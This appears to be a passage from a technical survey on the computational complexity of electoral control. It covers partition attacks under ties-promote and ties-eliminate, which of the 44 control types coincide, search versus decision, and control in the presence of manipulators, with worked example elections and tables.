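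With TP, approval voting is immune. If p is not the only winner, some rival has at least as many approvals as every other candidate. Approvals do not depend on who else is running, so this rival wins or ties in any first-round group, advances, and wins or ties in the final. Carleton and colleagues also prove immunity in NUW and extend the UW argument to every rule that satisfies WARP and always elects someone when anyone is running.

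Even so, both versions of the problem are in P.

### When one split is enough

The split that puts p on one side and everyone else on the other is useful beyond approval voting. By the theorem of Fitzsimmons and colleagues from the previous section, it is the only split the chair has to test in constructive run-off partition with TE in NUW, under any rule that satisfies unique-WARP. The problem is therefore in P whenever the winners are easy to compute. With 40 candidates, the chair tests one split instead of more than 500 billion.

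The proof relies on TE, which lets at most one rival leave the large group. Under TP, several can leave it together, so the chair may do better by separating them. An artificial rule for candidates a, b and p shows how. If a and b are both running, they both win. Otherwise, p wins alone if p is running, and a candidate who runs unopposed wins. This rule satisfies unique-WARP. If p is alone in one group, TP promotes both a and b from the other, and p loses the final. If the chair instead groups p with a, p eliminates a, meets only b in the final and wins.

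For ordinary partition of candidates with TE, the same test is enough if the rule satisfies WARP as well as unique-WARP. The chair puts all of p's rivals in the first-round group and gives p a bye. If p still does not win, and would not win even as the only candidate, WARP implies that p cannot win in any larger field, so no split can help.

Otherwise some rival r won the first-round group alone and p then failed to win against r. Two facts follow:

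- By unique-WARP, r is the only winner of every smaller field that includes r but not p.
- By WARP, p is not a winner of any field that includes r.

In any other split, p is eliminated if p and r are both in the first-round group. If r is in that group without p, r wins it and reaches the final. If r is not in that group, r has a bye to the final. So whenever p reaches the final, r is there too, and p does not win.

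### When both tie rules give the same complexity

More possible finals do not always make a problem hard. Destructive partition of voters under approval voting is in P with both tie rules. If p is the only winner of the full election, p would also win any final, so the chair has to eliminate p in both groups. The chair only needs one rival, a, who stops p in the first group and another, b, who stops p in the second, and can check every pair of rivals.

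With TE, each rival only has to tie with p. With TP, each has to beat p outright. For a given pair, four kinds of voter matter:

- A voters approve a but neither b nor p.
- B voters approve b but neither a nor p.
- L voters approve both a and b but not p.
- W voters approve p but neither a nor b.

Voters who approve p and just one of the two rivals can go into that rival's group, where they do not affect the rival's lead over p. The two leads then add up to at most A + B + L − W. This sum must be at least 0 with TE and at least 2 with TP.

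The March 2026 correction concerns a second condition in the TP algorithm. Each group needs at least one voter who approves its challenger but not p. The original algorithm rejected a pair unless A and B were both positive, but L voters can also provide the necessary approval in either group. The corrected condition is that either A and B are both positive or L is positive.

A second counterexample in the correction has eight voters. Three approve a and p, three approve b and p, and two approve a and b. Candidate p leads with six approvals to five each for a and b. Here A and B are both 0, so the original algorithm reported that control was impossible. But the chair can put one of the last two voters in each group:

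| Group | Approvals for p | Approvals for a | Approvals for b | Who advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters for a and p, one for a and b | 3 | 4 | 1 | a |
| Three voters for b and p, one for a and b | 3 | 1 | 4 | b |

About two decades after the algorithm was published, Kerstin Neu found an election on which it failed. The error could make the algorithm miss a successful attack, but never report one that did not exist. The algorithm for TE did not need to change.

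A problem can be hard even when there are few possible finals. For example, constructive partition of voters under approval voting is NP-complete even with TE. The chair can list the possible finals quickly, but it is hard to determine whether any split produces one that p wins.

The proofs for both tie rules adapt the exact-cover reduction for deleting voters, in which the 3m elements are candidates and each listed set of three elements has its own voter. To make p the only winner of a group, the chair has to send enough of these set voters to the other group to cover every element. The reduction must also limit the chair to sending at most m of them, so that the cover is exact.

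For TP, Hemaspaandra and colleagues enforce this limit with two extra candidates, x and y. All the set voters also approve y, and another m + 1 voters approve only x. Further voters ensure that every candidate except x ties with p over the whole electorate. For p to win alone, only x can join it in the final, so x must win the second group outright. Because x has m + 1 approvals, it can do this only if the chair sends at most m set voters to that group.

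This election would not work for TE. If the chair sent m + 1 set voters to the second group, x and y could tie and drop out, and p would win with a cover that was not exact. The proof for TE therefore adds more candidates and voters. In the new election, m set voters make x and y tie, but m + 1 make y the only winner of the second group, and y then beats p in the final.

According to Faliszewski and colleagues, constructive partition of candidates is NP-complete under Copeland voting with both tie rules, as it is under plurality. Their reduction for run-off partition uses an election designed for NUW in the TP case and one designed for UW in the TE case, matching what each tie rule requires for a candidate to advance from a first-round group.

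*Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012) proves that Schulze voting, a rule based on chains of head-to-head comparisons, resists partition of voters under both tie rules. For constructive control, the two reductions from 3SAT, one for each tie rule, use the same voters to represent the variables and differ only in some of the other voters.

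## Which of the 44 control problems are the same problem?

The 44 standard control types describe only 40 different problems. The four destructive types that partition candidates under ties-eliminate (TE) have the same answer as each other for every election under every voting rule. Two of the destructive types that partition candidates under ties-promote (TP) also always have the same answer as each other. Researchers treated these as separate problems for years and sometimes proved the same result twice without noticing. More types coincide under particular voting rules.

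### What it means for two types to be the same

A control problem is the set of its yes-instances, so we can compare two types only if they take the same input. Such types are *compatible*. For example, the input for adding voters includes a list of people who could still register. The input for deleting voters has no such list, so the two types are incompatible. The 44 types form five groups:

| Input | Control types | Number of types | Pairs within the group |
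|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, V, p | Adding candidates without limit | 4 | 6 |
| C, A, V, p, k | Adding candidates | 4 | 6 |
| C, V, W, p, k | Adding voters | 4 | 6 |
| C, V, p, k | Deleting candidates, deleting voters | 8 | 28 |
| C, V, p | All partition types | 24 | 276 |
| Total | | 44 | 322 |

There are 946 pairs of types altogether, and the other 624 are incompatible.

Under a given voting rule, two compatible types *collapse* if they have the same yes-instances, and *separate* otherwise. Carleton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of separation. In a *containment*, every yes-instance of one type is also a yes-instance of the other, but not vice versa. The unique-winner (UW) and nonunique-winner (NUW) versions of a type often differ in this way, because one is stricter than the other. Two types are *incomparable* if each has a yes-instance that the other lacks.

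For a constructive chair under plurality, deleting candidates and deleting voters are incomparable. Chavrimootoo and colleagues show this with two small elections:

- Two voters rank a > b, and the chair wants b to win with at most one deletion. Deleting candidate a works, but if the chair deletes a voter, a still wins.
- Two voters rank a > b > c > d, one ranks d > a > b > c, and the chair wants d to win with at most two deletions. Deleting the first two voters works. Deleting two of d's rivals leaves a third, who beats d by two to one.

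The same elections work for any rule under which a candidate whom most voters rank first always wins alone.

A separation of this kind does not depend on whether P and NP differ. Under plurality, partition of voters is in P with TE and NP-complete with TP, so the two types must be different if P ≠ NP. The earlier five-vote election, in which the chair can make c win under TE but not under TP, proves that they are different without that assumption.

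Some control types that look different can coincide under an unusual voting rule. For example, if a rule never elects anyone, the chair can never make a preferred candidate win. Constructive control by deleting voters and constructive control by deleting candidates are then the same problem, because neither has any yes-instances.

### The seven universal collapses

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton discovered two groups of types that coincide under every voting rule:

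- DC-PC-TE-UW, DC-PC-TE-NUW, DC-RPC-TE-UW and DC-RPC-TE-NUW
- DC-PC-TP-NUW and DC-RPC-TP-NUW

There are seven pairs, six in the first group and one in the second. The paper's 2012 version is almost entirely about NUW and lists two of them, while the 2020 journal version lists all seven.

Each group has a single condition for success. Here, a field is any set of candidates that includes p, and all the voters vote on it.

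- **TE, in either winner model:** the chair can stop p exactly when there is a field in which p is not the only winner.
- **TP in NUW:** the chair can stop p exactly when there is a field in which p is not a winner at all.

To prove the first condition, suppose that p is not the only winner of some field D. The chair makes D a first-round group and puts everyone else in the other group, or gives them a bye in PC. Since p does not win D alone, TE eliminates p before the final. So p neither wins nor ties, and the chair succeeds in both winner models.

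Conversely, suppose that some split stops p. If p was eliminated in the first round, p was not the only winner of its group, so that group is the field we need. If p reached the final, p tied or lost there, so the finalists are the field we need.

The proof for TP in NUW is the same, with "not a winner" in place of "not the only winner". TP eliminates p from a group only if p is not one of the group's winners, and in NUW the chair succeeds in the final only if p is not one of the final's winners.

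The proof turns any attack that succeeds in the final into one that succeeds in the first round. In the earlier plurality election, three voters rank the candidates c > a > b > d, two rank them a > d > b > c, and two rank them b > d > a > c. If the chair puts a, b and d in one group, a wins it by five votes to two and then beats c in the final by four to three. The chair could instead have put these two finalists in a group at the start and eliminated c there.

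*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* had already stated both conditions in passing, in a proof about Copeland voting. It did not note that problems with the same condition are the same problem.

The TE condition, that p is not the only winner in some field, holds exactly when a chair who could delete any number of p's rivals could stop p from winning alone. Destructive partition of candidates under TE is therefore the same problem as destructive deletion of candidates with no limit on the number deleted, which is not one of the 44 types.

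### Why ties-promote in the unique-winner model is different

In UW, a destructive chair only has to make p tie. But if the chair makes p tie in the first round instead of the final, then under TP p advances with the other first-round winners and may win the smaller final alone.

Five votes under plurality show the effect:

- two votes p > d > x
- two votes d > p > x
- one vote x > p > d

When all three candidates run, p and d tie with two votes each. Without x, p beats d three to two, and without d, p beats x four to one.

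In PC, the chair can leave the first-round group empty, so everyone goes straight to the final, where p and d tie. In RPC, every candidate has to get through a first-round group, and x can do so only by being alone in one, which leaves p to eliminate d in the other. So p never meets both rivals in the final and is always the only winner.

The answers for this election cover all eight destructive types that partition candidates:

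| Can the chair stop p? | UW | NUW |
|---|---|---|
| PC with TE | Yes | Yes |
| RPC with TE | Yes | Yes |
| PC with TP | Yes | No |
| RPC with TP | No | No |

The four answers for TE are yes because the chair can put all three candidates in one group, where the tie eliminates p. The two answers for TP in NUW are no because p wins or ties in every field.

There are also plurality elections in which RPC succeeds and PC fails, since Carleton and colleagues classify these two TP types as incomparable in UW. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton had already separated them, but with an artificial rule that depends on the candidates' names.

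Carleton and colleagues also prove that TE is always at least as favourable as TP to a destructive chair who partitions candidates. If an attack under TP in UW succeeds, p either loses in the first round or fails to win the final alone. In both cases, p is not the only winner among some set of candidates, so an attack under TE succeeds too.

### No other types coincide under every rule

For each of the remaining 315 compatible pairs, Carleton and colleagues found elections that separate the two types. They needed only plurality elections, so plurality has no collapses beyond the universal seven either.

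One of these elections, with a single vote a > b, separates every constructive partition type from every destructive one, 144 pairs in all, because a wins and b loses however the chair partitions the election. Other pairs needed elections with up to seven candidates and 18 votes. The researchers found many of the elections by random computer search, and no search took more than 21 seconds of processor time. They checked every example with separately written programs.

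The collapses complicate the common practice of comparing voting rules by how many control types each one resists. A rule that resists destructive partition of candidates under TE can be counted as resisting four control types when there is only one NP-hard problem. Carleton and colleagues see a case for counting all four, since the chair follows a different procedure in each. Merging them would also make totals harder to compare, because different rules have different collapses and would be scored out of different numbers. They consider the total less important than knowing which attacks a rule resists, so that an organisation can choose a rule that resists the attacks it expects.

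### One more collapse for veto

Under veto, DC-PV-TE-UW and DC-PV-TE-NUW are the same problem. With at least three candidates, the answer to both is always yes. The chair picks two of p's rivals, d and e, and splits the voters into those who rank e last and those who don't. Nobody in the first group ranks d last, so p can at best tie with d there. Nobody in the second group ranks e last, so p can at best tie with e. TE therefore eliminates p in both groups.

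With two candidates, the only attack that could work in UW but not in NUW is one that makes p tie with the rival in the final. All voters take part in the final, so the two must also have tied in the original election. The chair can then keep all voters together, so that the tie eliminates both candidates in the first round.

These two types separate under plurality, as six votes show:

- three votes p > d > e > f
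- one vote d > e > f > p
- one vote e > d > f > p
- one vote f > d > e > p

If the chair puts d's supporter alone in one group, d and p meet in the final and tie at three votes each, so the chair succeeds in UW. The chair cannot succeed in NUW. One group always contains at least two of p's supporters, and no rival has more than one supporter, so p always reaches the final. At most one rival can join p there, and that rival can at best tie with p.

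### Fourteen more for approval voting

Under approval voting, DC-PC-TP-UW and DC-RPC-TP-UW join the four universal TE types to form a group of six. This group has 15 collapsing pairs, nine of them new.

In all six types, the chair succeeds exactly when p is not already the only winner. If p is the only winner, no partition of candidates can change that, because approval voting satisfies unique-WARP. Otherwise, some rival d wins or ties for first place. The chair can then put all the candidates in one first-round group. TE eliminates p, while TP sends d to the final with the same number of approvals as before, so p is not the only winner of the final.

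This last step fails in the plurality election with p, d and x, where d ties with p in the first round but loses the final because x's supporter switches to p.

The other five collapses under approval voting are these:

| Types that coincide | Why they coincide |
|---|---|
| DC-PV-TE-UW and DC-PV-TE-NUW | If p ties with d in the final, d has as many approvals as p overall. Keeping all the voters together then eliminates p. |
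| CC-PC-TP-UW and CC-RPC-TP-UW | The chair succeeds exactly when p already wins alone. |
| CC-PC-TP-NUW and CC-RPC-TP-NUW | The chair succeeds exactly when p already wins or ties. |
| CC-PC-TE-UW and CC-RPC-TE-UW | A successful split for one also works for the other, if p's group is the one with the bye in PC. |
| CC-PC-TE-NUW and CC-RPC-TE-NUW | As in UW, except that the chair may first have to move candidates who tie with p. |

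The last row needs the exception because p may have a bye in PC alongside candidates with as many approvals as p. In RPC they would tie with p in the first round, and TE would eliminate p. The chair avoids this by moving them to the other group. At most one of them can then reach the final, where it would only tie with p, and a tie is enough for p to win in NUW.

Approval voting also has unexpected containments. Whenever the chair can stop p with one of the six destructive types above, partitioning the voters under TP in UW also works. The chair puts all the voters in one group and leaves the other empty. Every candidate ties at zero in the empty group and advances, so the final is a rerun of the original election, which p does not win alone.

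### Separations that hold for whole classes of rules

Carleton and colleagues used specific elections to separate control types one pair at a time. Chavrimootoo and colleagues instead look for general reasons why two types must differ.

Their broadest result is that no constructive type coincides with a destructive one under any voting rule. The proof uses an election with one voter and one candidate, p, in which the chair has nobody to add and may not delete anyone. If the rule elects p, the constructive answer is yes and the destructive answer is no; if it elects nobody, the answers are reversed. Partition makes no difference, because p is the only candidate who could reach the final, and the one voter votes there as before. Ties are impossible, so the proof covers both winner models and both tie rules.

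This settles 172 of the 322 pairs. The two types in each of these pairs are also incomparable under any rule that lets a lone voter decide between two candidates. If the voter chooses p over q and the chair has no useful action, the constructive answer is yes for p and no for q, and the destructive answer is the reverse.

By a second theorem, for each goal and each of the five ways of adding or deleting, the UW and NUW winner models give the same problem exactly when the voting rule never produces more than one winner.

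One direction is immediate, because "a winner" and "the only winner" mean the same thing if there are never two. For the other direction, take an election in which p ties for first place, and leave the chair with nothing to do. For deleting, set k = 0. For adding, also make the list of possible newcomers empty. The result is then the original tie:

| Goal | UW | NUW |
|---|---|---|
| Make p win | No | Yes |
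| Stop p from winning | Yes | No |

So a single tied election is enough to separate the two versions of all ten problems.

The theorem does not extend to partition problems. Approval voting and veto both allow ties, but the UW and NUW versions of DC-PV-TE coincide under each. A partition problem has no limit to set to zero, and the chair can use the first round to turn a tie into an elimination.

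### Seven more voting rules

Chavrimootoo and colleagues also classified the 322 pairs for seven more rules, leaving nine relationships open. They found 64 new collapses and 1,901 new separations. More than half of the separations follow from their general theorems, and they used a computer search to find elections that show the rest.

Besides Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs, the rules are:

- **Llull**, which is Copeland voting with a full point for a tie.
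- **Bucklin**, which counts first places, then first and second places, and so on until at least one candidate has the support of a majority.
- **Fallback**, which applies Bucklin to the candidates each voter approves, and uses approval voting if nobody reaches a majority.
- **Normalized range voting**, in which voters score candidates from 0 to k and the count stretches each ballot to the full range.

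The table includes the earlier results for plurality, veto and approval voting. Each row adds up to 322.

| Voting rule | Collapses | Containments | Incomparable pairs | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7 | 38 | 277 | 0 |
| Veto | 8 | 58 | 256 | 0 |
| Approval | 21 | 88 | 213 | 0 |
| Normalized range voting (k ≥ 2) | 7 | 38 | 277 | 0 |
| Bucklin | 7 | 38 | 277 | 0 |
| Fallback | 7 | 38 | 277 | 0 |
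| Copeland (half a point for a tie) | 16 | 32 | 270 | 4 |
| Llull | 16 | 36 | 267 | 3 |
| Schulze | 16 | 30 | 274 | 2 |
| Ranked pairs | 62 | 0 | 260 | 0 |

In the unclassified cases, nobody yet knows whether one type contains the other, for example whether every yes-instance of CC-PC-TP-NUW under Llull is also a yes-instance of CC-PC-TE-NUW.

Copeland, Llull and Schulze have the same group of six types as approval voting, though for a different reason. Under these rules, the chair can stop p from winning exactly when p is not the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is the only winner in any set of candidates that includes it, so no partition of candidates can help the chair. If p is not the Condorcet winner, some rival q at least ties with p head to head. Under TE, the chair can then eliminate p by grouping it with q.

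The same group works under TP if q beats p. In the remaining case, nobody beats p but q ties with p, and the chair puts q alone in one group and everyone else in the other. Under Schulze, any candidate who wins the larger group along with p must also tie with p head to head. Candidate p therefore ties with every other finalist and cannot win the final alone.

Ranked pairs accounts for 55 of the 64 new collapses. Chavrimootoo and colleagues use a version with a fixed order for breaking ties, which always produces a single winner. The two winner models then coincide, and so do TE and TP, because no first-round group ever has tied winners. The 62 collapses arise as follows:

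| Types that coincide under ranked pairs | Collapsing pairs |
|---|---|
| UW and NUW, for five add or delete actions and two goals | 10 |
| All four constructive types of PV | 6 |
| All four destructive types of PV | 6 |
| All four constructive types of PC | 6 |
| All four constructive types of RPC | 6 |
| All eight destructive types of PC and RPC | 28 |

The same collapses hold under every rule that never has more than one winner, including Condorcet voting.

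### When deciding is easy but finding the attack may not be

A real chair would want to know how to carry out an attack, not just whether one exists. Finding the attack is a *search problem*. In almost every published case, a fast algorithm for the decision also produces the attack. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton asked whether this has to be so, and found that the answer depends on the control type. They worked in NUW:

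| Action | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting candidates or voters | An easy decision makes the search easy | An easy decision makes the search easy |
| Partition of voters | The search may still be hard | The search may still be hard |
| Partition or run-off partition of candidates | The search may still be hard | An easy decision makes the search easy |

For adding and deleting, the chair can build an attack by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the chair can succeed by adding at most k voters. The chair picks an available voter and asks whether success is still possible after adding that voter, with k − 1 additions left. If so, the chair adds the voter, and otherwise discards the voter. The chair then moves on to the next voter, so the process needs at most one question per voter.

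For destructive partition of candidates, the method relies on the conditions behind the universal collapses. Under TP, the chair looks for a field in which p does not win. The chair first asks whether the full election contains such a field. If it does, the chair tries removing one of p's rivals and asks again, leaving that rival out if the answer is still yes. Once removing any remaining rival would change the answer to no, p must lose in the field that remains, so the chair uses that field as the first-round group.

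The negative results assume that P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which both yes-answers and no-answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but it holds if factoring large numbers is hard. By the Borodin–Demers theorem, it implies that there is a set of logical formulas that a computer can quickly recognise and that all have solutions, but no fast algorithm finds a solution for every one.

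Factoring shows how that could happen. We can write a formula whose solutions are the prime factors of a very large number. We know the formula has a solution, because every whole number above 1 has prime factors, but to solve it we would have to find them.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues build such formulas into artificial voting rules. For constructive run-off partition, their candidates are p, a second candidate q, and two candidates for each variable of a formula, one for "true" and one for "false". The candidates' names encode the formula, and the rule ignores the votes:

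- If p runs with exactly one candidate for each variable, and those values solve the formula, p wins.
- If q runs with exactly one candidate for each variable, q wins whether or not the values solve the formula.
- If only p and q run, p wins.
- In every other case, nobody wins.

For p to win the final, both p and q have to reach it. The chair must therefore group p with values that solve the formula, and q with the leftover values. Such a split always exists if the formula comes from the Borodin–Demers set and all the candidates are present, so it is easy to decide whether there is one. But any successful split gives a solution to the formula, so no fast algorithm can always find such a split.

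Nobody would use this rule in a real election, but the result shows that a fast decision algorithm for partition does not by itself prove that the chair can find the attack quickly.

### Do collapsing types also share their attacks?

Two problems with the same yes-instances can still differ in how hard it is to find a solution. "Is N a whole number above 1?" and "Does N have a prime factorisation?" always have the same answer, but only the second has a solution that may be hard to find, namely the factorisation.

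Control types that collapse can also require different attacks. In the five-vote election with p, d and x, a chair using PC with TE can leave the first-round group empty so that p ties in the final. This works in UW but not in NUW, where the chair has to put all three candidates in the first-round group so that the tie eliminates p.

*Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, published in a journal in 2026, proves that for the seven universal collapses, converting one attack into the other is easy if the winners are easy to compute. The procedure, which follows the earlier proof, runs the attack, finds the contest in which p failed, and makes the candidates in that contest the new first-round group. This takes at most three winner calculations. The paper also gives conversions for the additional collapses under veto and approval voting.

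If finding an attack is easy for one member of a collapsing pair, it is also easy for the other. For every collapsing type under approval voting, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an attack whenever one exists. The same is true of the additional collapsing pair under veto. Under plurality, finding an attack is NP-hard for all six types in the universal collapses.

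## How does the classification change when some voters are manipulators?

Manipulators add a second set of choices to a control problem. They may help or oppose the chair, and if they oppose the chair, the answer can depend on who acts first. Under a rule whose winners are easy to compute, control with helpful manipulators stays in NP. With hostile manipulators, it can rise to classes above NP that researchers believe are harder.

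Fitzsimmons and colleagues define three versions of each control type. In all three, the chair knows who the manipulators are and how everyone else votes, but the manipulators' votes are not fixed at the start.

- **Cooperative (M+):** the chair chooses both the control action and the manipulators' votes.
- **Chair first (CF):** the chair acts, and the manipulators then vote so as to make the chair fail.
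- **Manipulators first (MF):** the manipulators commit to their votes, and the chair then acts.

In one example of M+, the head of a computer science department wants to hire a particular candidate. The head splits the department into two subcommittees, one to judge teaching and one to judge research, and also decides how every colleague in the head's own research group votes.

In CF and MF, the manipulators try to stop p from winning if the chair's goal is constructive, and to make p win if it is destructive. They have no favourite candidate. The answer is yes if the chair can succeed and no if the manipulators can prevent it, so the manipulators' side doesn't need a separate set of problems.

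Partition has two rounds of voting, so the classification also depends on whether manipulators can change their votes between rounds. In the basic versions, their first-round votes also count in the final. With *revoting*, they can change their votes once they know the finalists. This can help hostile manipulators and never hurts them, since they can keep their original votes.

### Deleting voters in three versions

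In control by deleting voters, the input consists of the candidates, the ordinary votes V, the manipulators W, the distinguished candidate p and a limit k. The chair may delete any set D of at most k voters, including manipulators. Let w stand for the manipulators' votes. With ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all", the constructive versions are as follows:

| Version | Question | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
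| M+ | Is there a set D, and are there votes w, such that p wins? | ∃D ∃w |
| CF | Is there a set D such that p wins for all votes w? | ∃D ∀w |
| MF | For all votes w, is there a set D such that p wins? | ∀w ∃D |

Fitzsimmons and colleagues use the nonunique-winner model (NUW), so a tie for first place counts as a win. The destructive versions replace "p wins" with "p does not win". The other control types follow the same patterns, with a different action in place of D. When the chair adds voters, the manipulators may be among the registered voters, the unregistered voters or both.

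Every yes-instance of CF is also a yes-instance of MF. If deleting one set D works against all possible manipulator votes, the chair can still delete D after the manipulators vote. Every yes-instance of MF is also a yes-instance of M+, which only requires an action that works for some choice of votes.

### An election in which the order matters

A yes-instance of MF need not be a yes-instance of CF, because a chair who acts second can adapt to the votes. A small weighted Borda election, which follows a construction by Fitzsimmons and colleagues, shows the difference. In a weighted election, a voter of weight 3 counts as three identical votes.

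The candidates are p, a and b, and the only registered voters are two manipulators, of weights 1 and 3. Two unregistered voters have weight 5 each, and one ranks p > a > b while the other ranks p > b > a. The chair wants p to win and may add at most one of the unregistered voters.

Suppose that the manipulators vote first. Ranking p last is the best they can do, since moving p down never gives p more points or a rival fewer. That leaves four possibilities, and the chair answers each by adding the voter who ranks the weaker rival second:

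| Weight-1 manipulator | Weight-3 manipulator | Points for a and b | Voter added | Final points for p, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > p | a > b > p | 8 and 4 | p > b > a | 10, 8 and 9 |
| b > a > p | a > b > p | 7 and 5 | p > b > a | 10, 7 and 10 |
| a > b > p | b > a > p | 5 and 7 | p > a > b | 10, 10 and 7 |
| b > a > p | b > a > p | 4 and 8 | p > a > b | 10, 9 and 8 |

Candidate p wins alone or ties every time, so the answer for MF is yes.

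Now suppose the chair acts first. If the chair adds the voter who ranks p > a > b, both manipulators vote a > b > p, and a beats p by 13 points to 10. If the chair adds the other voter, they vote b > a > p, and b wins by the same score. If the chair adds nobody, p has no points. Since p loses in all three cases, the answer for CF is no.

The chair's success in MF depends on the weights and the winner model. Two manipulators of weight 2 could vote a > b > p and b > a > p, giving each rival six points. Whichever voter the chair then added would lift one rival to 11, one more than p. In the unique-winner model (UW), manipulators of weights 1 and 3 can stop the chair in either order by forcing a tie.

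### Classes above NP

The patterns of ∃ and ∀ correspond to complexity classes, provided that each choice has a short description and a computer can check the final result in polynomial time. NP has the pattern ∃, because every yes-instance has a short proof. coNP has the pattern ∀, and its problems are those in which every no-instance has a short proof. One example is deciding whether p is safe from a group of manipulators, since a set of manipulators' votes that defeats p proves that p is not safe.

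Alternating the two symbols leads to the higher levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*:

| Class | Pattern | Level |
|---|---|---|
| NP | ∃ | First |
| coNP | ∀ | First |
| NP^NP | ∃∀ | Second |
| coNP^NP | ∀∃ | Second |
| coNP^(NP^NP) | ∀∃∀ | Third |

NP^NP contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer checking a proof could get instant answers to questions in NP, the class named in the exponent. Two identical quantifier symbols in a row count as one, since two consecutive choices by the same side amount to one longer choice.

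If P equalled NP, all of these classes would equal P. Researchers expect each level to contain problems that the level below does not, but nobody has proved it.

All the problems in question are intractable if P ≠ NP, but Fitzsimmons and colleagues point out that the exact complexity level affects which solvers are likely to work. SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logical formulas, often do well on NP-complete problems but are unlikely to suit NP^NP-complete ones. For those, the researchers suggest solvers for answer set programming, a form of logic programming. Fitzsimmons, Edith Hemaspaandra and two other researchers had already used such solvers on NP^NP-complete control problems.

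### How high the complexity can go

For any voting rule whose winners a computer can find in polynomial time, the patterns give upper bounds on the complexity. The bounds in the table come from Fitzsimmons and colleagues, except the one marked with an asterisk. The bounds apply to both constructive and destructive control.

| Action | M+ | CF | MF | MF with revoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting candidates, adding voters | NP | NP^NP | coNP^NP | – |
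| Deleting voters | NP | coDP | coNP^NP | – |
| Partition of voters or run-off partition of candidates, TE | NP | NP^NP | coNP^NP | coNP^NP |
| Partition of candidates, TE | NP | NP^NP | coNP^NP | coNP^(NP^NP)* |
| All three partition actions, TP | NP | NP^NP | coNP^NP | coNP^(NP^NP) |

Most entries follow from the quantifier patterns. In M+, the chair's side makes both choices, so ∃∃ becomes ∃. In CF, revoting does not change the bound because the manipulators make two choices in a row after the chair acts, so ∃∀∀ becomes ∃∀. In MF with revoting, the manipulators vote, the chair chooses a partition, and the manipulators vote again, which produces ∀∃∀.

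The bound for deleting voters in CF is lower than the CF pattern suggests, because the chair can delete the manipulators. Suppose a successful plan deletes an ordinary voter and keeps a manipulator. The plan still works if the chair deletes the manipulator instead, because the ordinary voter then casts a vote that the manipulator could have cast, and the original plan worked against every vote the manipulator could cast.

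The chair can therefore delete manipulators first, and only has to decide how many voters to delete. Deleting as many as possible is not always best. Under an artificial rule that elects everyone when there are four voters and nobody when there are fewer, a constructive chair with four voters should delete none. With m manipulators, there are two ways to succeed:

1. The chair deletes at most m voters, all of them manipulators, and the remaining manipulators cannot stop the chair. For each number of deletions, this is a coNP question.
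2. The chair deletes all m manipulators and then succeeds by deleting ordinary voters within the limit. This is plain control, which is in NP.

A problem is in *coDP* if its yes-instances are the union of those of an NP problem and those of a coNP problem, as they are here. Fitzsimmons and colleagues classified these problems as NP^NP in 2014 and later corrected this. The argument does not work for MF, where the manipulators' votes are already fixed when the chair acts and deleting someone else may be more useful.

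### Revoting and the tie rule

With revoting in MF, the tie rule can change the level of the hierarchy. In partition of voters under ties-eliminate (TE), each group sends at most one candidate to the final. With two finalists, p and d, each manipulator can only vote p > d or d > p. Votes are anonymous, so only the number of manipulators who choose each ranking matters. Ten manipulators, for example, have only 11 different ways to vote.

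A computer can try them all, so the last ∀ becomes part of the polynomial-time check and ∀∃∀ shrinks to ∀∃. This count assumes that the manipulators have equal weights. Under ties-promote (TP), many candidates may reach the final and the number of possible rankings grows exponentially, so the last ∀ has to stay.

The same count works for run-off partition of candidates under TE, where again at most one candidate from each group reaches the final. It does not work for ordinary partition of candidates, because everyone in C₂ goes straight to the final, which can be almost as large as the original field. The 2020 journal version by Fitzsimmons and colleagues nevertheless gives coNP^NP for all three actions under TE, with no separate argument for ordinary partition of candidates.

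That bound is too low for ordinary partition of candidates, unless the second and third levels are equal. The following construction, which is not in their paper, proves this. It starts from a statement of the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z, the formula ψ is true", where x, y and z each consist of n true-or-false values. Deciding whether such statements are true is complete for the third level.

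The election has a single voter, who is a manipulator. The candidates are p, whose name encodes ψ, a candidate s, markers t₁, …, tₙ, and a "true" and a "false" candidate for each xᵢ and each yᵢ. The rule works like this:

- **First-round field:** if the candidates are s, all the markers and one candidate for each xᵢ and yᵢ, the rule reads xᵢ as true when the voter ranks tᵢ above s. If every xᵢ candidate in this field has the opposite value, s wins alone. Otherwise nobody wins.
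- **Final field:** if the candidates are p, s and one candidate for each xᵢ and yᵢ, those candidates determine x and y. The rule reads zᵢ as true when the voter ranks the candidate for xᵢ above s. If ψ is true, p wins, and otherwise nobody does.
- **Any field with t₁ but neither p nor s:** t₁ wins alone.
- **Any other field:** nobody wins.

Candidate p can win only if the final includes s and no markers. If the chair gives both p and s a bye, t₁ wins the first round and keeps p from winning the final. If p is in the first-round group, p can win that round only if all the markers have byes, and the markers then keep p from winning the final. So the chair has to give p a bye and put s in the first-round group with the markers and one candidate for each xᵢ and yᵢ. Then s advances only if the xᵢ candidates left in C₂ match the manipulator's first vote.

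The manipulator's first vote therefore sets x, the chair's partition sets y, and the manipulator's second vote sets z. The chair can always make p win exactly when the original statement is true. In 2014, Fitzsimmons and colleagues placed every partition type with revoting in MF at the third level, which was correct for this type. An October 2020 correction to the journal version concerns a different table.

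### Which hardness carries over

M+, CF and MF are all the same as plain control when there are no manipulators. So if a control problem is NP-hard under some rule, all its versions with manipulators are NP-hard too. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these versions also solves plain control.

Hardness also carries over from plain manipulation, but only to control by adding or deleting. If the chair may not add or delete anyone (k = 0), only the manipulators have a choice. The M+ problem then asks whether they can achieve the chair's goal, so constructive manipulation reduces to constructive control and destructive manipulation to destructive control.

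In CF and MF with k = 0, a constructive chair succeeds exactly when the manipulators cannot stop p from winning, so the answer is the opposite of the answer to destructive manipulation. Constructive control is therefore coNP-hard if destructive manipulation is NP-hard. In the same way, destructive control is coNP-hard if constructive manipulation is NP-hard.

A competitive problem can be NP-hard because of control and coNP-hard because of manipulation. Such a problem is in neither NP nor coNP unless NP = coNP, but it is not necessarily complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

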